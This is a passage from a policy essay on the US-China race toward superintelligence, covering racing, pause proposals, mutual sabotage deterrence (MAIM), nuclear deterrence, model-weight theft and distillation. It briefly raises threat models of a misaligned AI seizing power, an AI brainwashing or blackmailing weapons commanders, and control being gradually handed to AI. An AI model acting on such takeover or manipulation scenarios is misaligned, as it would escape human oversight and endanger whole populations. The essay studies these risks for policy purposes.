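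Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration wants to, since it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They add that the plan assumes the United States could either intimidate Beijing into a safety agreement or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

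The danger to democracy is a good reply to people who want to race to defend it, but it does less to explain why states in general would hold back. Katzke and Futerman otherwise treat survival as states' main concern, and China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose. Those leaders may, however, fear the officer or engineer who would control the superintelligence.

### Dangers that alignment would not remove

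Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- A misaligned AI takes power.
- A person or small group uses an aligned AI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to keep its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- People hand more and more decisions to aligned AI, because those who refuse lose out to competitors, until human wishes no longer have much influence.

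Solving alignment would directly address only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. It might make misuse more likely, because an AI that does as it is told is more useful to a tyrant. The five dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to doubt the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no probabilities, but if five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23%. Some of the dangers could return with each new generation of AI, so a country that won the race safely could still face a catastrophe later.

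Much of the protection against these dangers depends on social change, which is slow. Better machine learning would not by itself persuade the losing country to refrain from war, or stop companies from gradually handing control to AI. A race also encourages secrecy, which keeps the public from learning what it needs to know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do cite evidence that AI can improve political discussion, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms-control agreements. But legislatures would still need time to debate, and institutions would still need time to adapt, even if AI research sped up.

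The argument is stronger for some of the listed risks than for others. War and careless development are plainly more likely in a race between states. But the gradual handover of decisions to AI comes from ordinary commercial competition, which would continue even if the United States and China agreed not to build superintelligence.

### If alignment proves easy

If alignment turns out to be easy, the dangers of war and tyranny remain, but winning becomes much more attractive. A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much this matters. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both, a risk that is absent if the winner paused for safety. The model gives the point at which each state would rather pause if the other does too.

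Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a small advantage usually decides the result. If we count a safe defeat as zero, the formula implies that mutual restraint is stable when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A government worried about extinction could easily believe that. But if racing gave the same head start with only a 2% risk of catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to be about 18 times as bad.

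The result is less encouraging for a state that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, which is how Katzke and Futerman describe a state concerned only with survival. On the same assumptions, such a state would hold back only if racing carried at least about a 39% risk of catastrophe. The true threshold should be lower, because the model leaves out war and domestic tyranny. Even so, fear of losing control cannot restrain a government that fears its rival just as much, unless it thinks losing control is quite likely.

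Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and whenever the more capable AI gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Of the two patterns they study, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger both are stable, so two companies that would do better by restraining themselves can remain stuck in a race.

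"Easy alignment" can also mean that safety research advances quickly, and in this model faster safety research favours restraint. But the companies can still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum speed at which they could develop AI.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. States have more to fear than the companies in the model, because they risk losing their independence and the companies risk only profits. Washington would also find it hard to accept the restraint they study, in which the leader eventually pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps going at full speed. Amodei proposes nearly the opposite, slowing down at home while using export controls to hold China back.

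### If a rival is going to race anyway

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than a loss of control. Racing therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% chance, so a state that cares only about its own survival will race.

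On these numbers, the answer changes only if the United States is more than 90% sure that China will not build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman nevertheless argue that checks on compliance would not have to be close to perfect, and the payoffs they use later imply that 11% confidence would be enough. The threshold is lower there mostly because they assume a larger advantage for mutual restraint over a race.

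Opponents of a pause expect China to carry on. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave a similar warning in September 2026.

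Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on what a state should do if one were. A government that sees the other side racing has more reason to fear domination and less reason to think an agreement is possible. If the United States races because it expects China to, it could therefore cause China to race. Mateusz compares this to the Soviet Union's rush to build an atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues add that only one side can win, and it might not be the United States. A country that provokes an avoidable race may therefore lose it.

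This is a good answer to people who think a Chinese race is inevitable, but it does not show that American restraint would prevent one. China might want the advantage for itself, or suspect that American laboratories were continuing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for longer, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Beijing might also misread American restraint. Chinese experts quoted by Qi say that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the aim of containing China.

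However, a pause can be reversible or partial, which limits the risk. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its competitors do not follow. A country with a six-month lead that tried this for two months would still be about four months ahead if its rival ignored the pause. Parrack suggests limiting the sacrifice in another way, by capping the computing power that laboratories use for research while letting everyone keep using AI. Irving acknowledges that companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following. Governments would find this even harder.

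A state can also reduce the danger while its rival races. Rendall and colleagues recommend giving away solutions to the alignment problem, since no country benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But sharing alignment solutions has a drawback, because a rival that thinks superintelligence has become safe to build has less reason to hold back.

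### From a shared interest to an agreement

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A shared interest in avoiding a race does not give them that confidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but do not estimate how likely rivals are to cooperate on AI.

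Katzke and Futerman go further and conclude that cooperation is achievable, partly because they see the situation as a trust dilemma. They also think that a superintelligence project's data centres would be too large to hide, that inspectors could tell such a project from most civilian AI, and that states could easily give up superintelligence because their economies do not yet depend on it.

That distinction was easier to draw in 2024, before AI systems did so much of the work of building their successors. The companies that use AI this way also sell it to the public, and a large data centre can serve customers or train a new model. Satellite images can show where the data centre is, but not which of these it is being used for. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

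Roussel and colleagues consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than technology, but they see some grounds for hope because polls, open letters and new government institutes suggest that people are taking the loss of control more seriously. In one poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. But most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and none of it shows what leaders in Washington or Beijing privately believe. A government that secretly thought alignment was easy would have a reason to cheat, and its rival could not rule this out by inspecting data centres.

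## The case for deterring any bid for dominance

Washington and Beijing might both want to avoid a race but not trust each other enough to call one off. Some strategists argue that they don't need to trust each other or win the race. If each government can wreck the other's project before it becomes decisive, and both know it, neither gains much by trying to build superintelligence alone.

The best-known version of the idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

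### Sabotage before the finish

Suppose a state sees a rival nearing superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to disable the project rather than wait. Their argument holds whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard, although much of the dispute over racing depends on that question.

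Proponents of deterrence describe a series of escalating responses. A state might begin by covertly interfering with a rival's training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks and later physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out how much force it needs.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will deter one another this way regardless, because they have the motive and can already sabotage one another's data centres. They recommend that governments make the standoff safer by discussing in advance which projects would provoke an attack, agreeing on the order in which they would escalate, and leaving data centres open to sabotage instead of fortifying them. States could later add inspections and a jointly controlled off switch. The other two parts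 of the strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

MAD kept the peace because a country that launched a nuclear attack could expect a devastating reply. Under MAIM, a country would attack before its rival had used its AI against anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first.

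Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. The comparison answers some objections, since a saboteur does not have to survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible. But it also means that decades without nuclear war are poor evidence that MAIM would work. And China and the United States, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

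### A line that rivals can see

For the threat to work, a rival must be able to tell when a project has crossed the line and must know where the project is. The attack would have to succeed, and the target has to believe it will come. A state that stays behind the line also needs some assurance that others will leave it alone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests the plan against a similar list from the study of military deterrence and finds it weak on most points.

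Hendrycks's example of a line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks rivals could hardly wait any longer than this to react. A developer can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and later events have strengthened it. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors. By then, companies had moved a long way towards full automation without any obvious moment for a rival to act.

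Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a fully automated project months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it, and that vague red lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a precise threshold, but a rival may not notice when a company's last few human researchers stop making decisions, whereas a government would notice that its power grid had failed.

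The largest data centres give off too much heat to put underground easily, so finding them is easier than judging what is inside them. Abecassis notes that even developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they can make it considerably more capable after training. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

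Spying could fill part of the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which helps rivals see what the laboratories are doing and also lets them steal models. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as a kind of maiming because it reduces one side's lead. Theft destroys nothing, but it leaves both sides with the more dangerous system.

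### What an attack could achieve

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI companies run different kinds of hardware at many sites. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

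A delay might be enough, however. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the lead is gone. This works only if the follower's project keeps going. If the leader retaliates and sets the follower back six months too, the six-month lead returns. Abecassis reports that in the war games he has seen, the two countries commonly sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly. That might give safety researchers some extra time, but the race would continue amid constant attacks.

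Rehman and colleagues add that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. If so, continuing is worthwhile even with a small chance of success. To deter a determined state, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which makes the attempt likely to fail. Punishment carries a greater risk of a wider war.

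The two losses differ once we consider what the rival does. A state that stops in return for its rival stopping is much better off than one that loses its data centres while the rival's keep running. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat is useful even against a state that will not stop, because that state must spend money on protection that could have gone to research, and may choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less.

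### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt MAIM mainly because the target of an attack can deter it. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Faced with that threat, China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could also fortify its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation. They call this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

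Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that strategic ideas can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a state that comes to accept such strikes late will have made few credible threats before then.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates how likely MAIM is to work with China as the follower. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same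 figures imply a 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These estimates are one analyst's guesses.

Reassurance is the least developed part of the plan. A state that can sabotage a rival's dangerous projects can also sabotage its harmless ones, so the rival may doubt that stopping would make it any safer. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI while racing ahead with its own. To back down, Washington would need to see China stop as well.

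### When states attack first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when a race would lead to war. They argue that this depends on how large and how fast a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. They conclude that the chance of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

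That is a problem for MAIM, which predicts that the follower will attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger continues after one side reaches AGI and may grow for the follower, because the leader could use force to stop it from catching up.

According to a later version of the paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country's advantage to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a trap for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack.

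### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia. China could therefore slow American AI by blockading or attacking the island, without attacking American territory. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is feasible partly because the chip supply is fragile, and say that a powerful state could interrupt that supply for months or years. An interruption would affect every American laboratory at once, so China would not need to hit hundreds of separate sites. China would suffer too, but perhaps less, because export controls already deny it most of the best chips.

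The effect would be slow, though. Chips already in American data centres would keep running and might be enough to complete an intelligence explosion if it took only months. To be sure of preventing one, China would have to act early, based on a forecast.

By moving against Taiwan, China would also be acting where the United States already threatens to respond. Abecassis uses Taiwan as his example of ordinary deterrence, in which Washington hints at military intervention and severe economic penalties if China invades. Washington could not easily tell whether China's aim was to take the island or to stop American AI, and an American offer to slow AI development would address only the second aim. Conversely, Delaney notes that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish.

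Building chip factories elsewhere would eventually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. But a Chinese government counting on this leverage would have a reason to use it before the factories opened.

### Whether the threat brings rivals to the table

Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as a natural route to cooperation. A wary government will not accept a voluntary halt unless it can detect and stop violations, and being able to spy on and sabotage a rival's project gives it some means of doing both. The threat of sabotage also gives the country in the lead a reason to negotiate early. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer a deal once it was sure to win, but it could not be sure if it expected sabotage along the way. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own development too, but that such a deal could last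 only if both sides had good ways to check for secret projects.

The same threat could make the final months of a race more dangerous, and Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr notes that a state that completes superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack, so it has a strong reason to hurry. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that rivals will launch unfinished and unsafe systems for fear of coming second. A trailing state that expects its rival to rush has to attack sooner, on weaker evidence.

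Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right about the fear, but less so about the preparations for attack. If the two governments agree on inspections early, they will seldom have to act on suspicion. Preparing their attacks first will give them more ways to strike but won't help them judge when to do so.

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Mazarr would add formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival might see fortifying data centres as a drastic escalation.

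Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no government faces sudden defeat. If he is right, fortified data centres remove a temptation to start a war, but they protect a country's bid for dominance if it can get far ahead of the others within months.

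## The case that no lead in AI would be decisive

Most of the strategists discussed so far, whether they want to win the race, call it off or deter it, accept that a large enough lead in AI would let its holder dominate everyone else. Sceptics of this view argue that countries gain power by using a technology widely rather than by inventing it first, that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind, and that rivals would copy the leader's work before it could exploit its lead. Some also doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, but one can expect an explosion and still think that nobody would conquer the world with it.

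### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions. He argues that the country that adopts a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country made the breakthrough. Such technologies, like electricity and the computer, keep improving and can be used in almost every industry, but they make a country much richer only when ordinary firms adopt them. That takes decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and train their staff. For these technologies, Ding therefore rejects the common view that the country that dominates a new industry early collects most of the profits and turns them into power.

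In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to America's wide use of machine tools and the many mechanical engineers it trained. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because American firms used computers more widely.

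Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). Their main example is electricity, which armed forces used to communicate, aim guns and drive submarines underwater. It changed war in many ways, but slowly, and it helped countries with strong existing electrical industries most. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow the same pattern. If they are right, the first country to build a superintelligence will still need years to turn it into military strength, and its rivals can also use that time.

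On this view, a ranking of AI models is a poor guide to national power. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private investors put 23 times as much into AI in the United States as in China, while China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. But robots are only one measure of adoption, and Ding argued in 2023 that China was much better at research than at spreading the results through its economy.

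Ding's cases concern economic growth over decades, but a government that fears sudden defeat worries about a much shorter period. Some weapons matter long before the technology behind them has spread. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. A cyberweapon might not even need factories. Past inventions also spread slowly partly because people had to work out how to use them, and AI might do much of that work itself.

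James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that AI would remove the delay. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he makes much the same point as Bauschard about drones and factories, and adds that fitting a new weapon into an army involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a lead of months would produce overwhelming conventional forces, but a weaker reason to dismiss attacks that consist mostly of software.

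### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak country can make itself too dangerous to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may win. Even a country that AI made many times richer could not safely invade a nuclear power.

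To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Fearon replies that the rival would have many ways to respond, even without advanced AI of its own.

| What AI might make possible | What a nuclear power could do about it |
|---|---|
| Tracking submarines throughout the oceans | Use decoys, or move submarines to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal |
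| Intercepting ballistic missiles | Use hypersonic or orbital weapons that change course at random, with more decoys |
| A near-perfect missile shield | Smuggle small bombs into the rival's country in advance, or release underwater drones near its ports |
| Breaking into command systems | Cut the systems off from outside networks, use printed tables of random codes, and program missiles before launch |

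Russia has already been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon's only answer to the suggestion that AI would also catch every smuggled bomb is that this "would really be something".

A disarming strike also has to work the first time. If it must destroy 200 launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it will destroy all of them only about 13% of the time. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the success rate to 82%, which still leaves a nearly one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also couldn't be sure which figure was right. Fearon points out that such a strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it against the real target. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the signals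 from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer, especially if the defender uses decoys.

Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are. Countermeasures such as redesigning submarines or producing enough decoys might take a country years. If the leader went from ordinary AI to superintelligence in a few months, its rival might not finish in time. The rival would do better to begin before the danger was clear, but some precautions, such as hiding bombs in foreign cities or building missiles that nobody can redirect after launch, would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

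Fearon also makes an exception for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who command the weapons, since cutting their computers off from the network would not help. Bostrom gives a similar example of a power that persuades the world's populations to lay down their arms. Fearon considers such abilities fanciful, and warns that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, no policy can protect us. He adds that racing for godlike powers would make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

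Nuclear weapons also protect a country's survival better than its lesser interests. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI might similarly let a country seize disputed territory. AI could, for instance, help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose. A misaligned AI might not care whether its makers' cities were destroyed, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own.

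His argument is a strong answer to the fear that a country with somewhat better AI could conquer China or the United States. It cannot rule out that a much more capable system would find a way, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says one would.

### Theft, hiring and published research

A leader would also have to keep its lead while it built weapons and trained troops, and a rival might narrow that lead by stealing the leader's model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would therefore get the product of an enormous training run almost for free.

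*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, describes 38 ways to steal them and proposes five levels of security.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as leading states' intelligence agencies |
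| 5 | Operations that those same organisations treat as a top priority |

A government that believed a model could decide the fate of the world would presumably make stealing it a top priority, so only level 5 would be enough. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections close to level 3. It said they covered criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Parrack warned in 2026 that the leading American laboratories were not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, which suggests that they still fall short of levels 4 and 5.

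Other leaks are harder to stop because research depends on them. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design modern language models are built on. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and by 2023 all eight of the paper's authors had left Google. Employees who leave take their experience with them, and they can also take trade secrets. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

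### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a follower train on the answers that a stronger model gives its users, without having to break in. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that a team can pay for a difficult answer once and use it many times.

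On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that they listed the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests. According to the Associated Press (2026), they also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

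China responded the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), the spokesperson called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use. The spokesperson said that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models extensively and that the United States was trying to protect a monopoly. The spokesperson added that China would retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, but was still willing to discuss the risks of AI.

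The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is legitimate than about whether it happens. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

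It can still keep a follower close behind the leader. It does less to help the follower get ahead, but a country that only wants to avoid domination may not need to get ahead.

### How many months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. A Chinese model's lag in months is the time since American models first reached the same score. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the answer depends on the method, because new models come out at intervals and two models rarely have exactly the same score. Suppose one American model scored 148 eight months ago, another scored 152 five months ago, and a Chinese model scores 150 today. The Chinese model is eight months behind if we match it with the weaker American model, five if we match it with the stronger one, and six and a half if we draw a straight line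 between the two.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, scores models on tests from five fields. Each gain of 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task, so a model that solved half of a set of equally hard tasks would then solve three-quarters of them. NDTV reports a separate estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *On Kimi K3* gives Mowshowitz's personal judgement of the model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

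| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 |
| British institute, reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026 | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 |

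The gap may have begun to widen since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The lead also differs greatly between tasks, which a single figure can't show. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building website interfaces. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the best recent models. Hacking matters more to military power than web design does. All these estimates compare released models, so they miss any stronger model that a laboratory keeps for itself.

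### A threshold or a distance

The value of a seven-month lead is unclear because a decisive advantage could depend on either of two conditions. One is an absolute threshold, a level of capability that lets the first to reach it dominate everyone who has not. The other is a required distance, meaning the leader must be some number of times as capable as its nearest rival, however capable both are.

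If an AI above some threshold can find every submarine in the ocean, a leader that is seven months ahead will be the only one able to do this for seven months. It wins if it can build and use the necessary weapons in that time. If domination instead requires the leader to be eight times as capable as the follower, its lead must be long enough for capability to double three times. A seven-month lead is more than enough if capability doubles every two months, but if it doubles once a year, the leader has to be three years ahead.

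Which condition applies depends largely on how the defender protects itself. Improving the follower's AI does not make seawater harder to see through, so finding a submarine is more like crossing a threshold. But the follower can use its own AI to find and repair faults in its computer networks. Fearon notes that if AI makes cyberattacks much stronger, it should also make cyberdefence much stronger, and that the net effect is unclear when both sides have it.

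Leaks keep the follower close, which helps prevent a decisive advantage if that advantage depends on a large lead. They help less if the leader only has to cross some threshold of capability, because they only shorten the time it is alone above it. Ding's argument then matters more, because if the leader takes years to deploy its weapons, rivals will also cross the threshold before it is ready. Fearon doubts that any realistic threshold would give a country power over a well-prepared nuclear state.

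Rivals would also have to agree on different things depending on whether they fear a threshold in capability or a large gap between them. If they fear a threshold, they need to keep everyone below it or make sure that nobody crosses it alone. Rivals who fear only a large gap can both keep advancing as long as neither gets far ahead.

### Cooperation without the fear of domination

If no lead in AI would be decisive, no country could win the race for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line, which is why people don't speak of a race for gross domestic product. Countries could still compete for wealth and influence, but a country that fell behind could catch up later, so it would have less reason to sabotage the leader. The leader, in turn, would have less reason to skip precautions.

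If the sceptics are right, states also lose one reason to cooperate, the fear that one of them might otherwise rule the world. Fearon finds other reasons in dangers that threaten them all. He worries most that AI will help terrorists and other small groups make biological and chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both came to want fewer countries to have nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing might likewise agree to keep the most dangerous biological uses of AI out of private hands. They could also share the danger of losing control of an AI, which could do great damage in both countries even if it couldn't conquer the world.

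Fearon is not very hopeful about such agreements, because scientists need wide access to the same tools that a terrorist would want, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden biological work from medical research. He expects even less cooperation against AI-made propaganda, which states themselves will be tempted to use. The leaks that stop one country from dominating the others also spread dangerous abilities to everyone else, so an open-weight model that helps China keep up with the United States can also help a terrorist.

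All of this assumes that governments agree with the sceptics. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, which may differ from what it can actually do.

### When months contain more progress

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that the figures in months reflect today's pace of progress. When Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 about six months behind, he added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If AI made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead between two laboratories would equal nearly six years of progress at the present rate.

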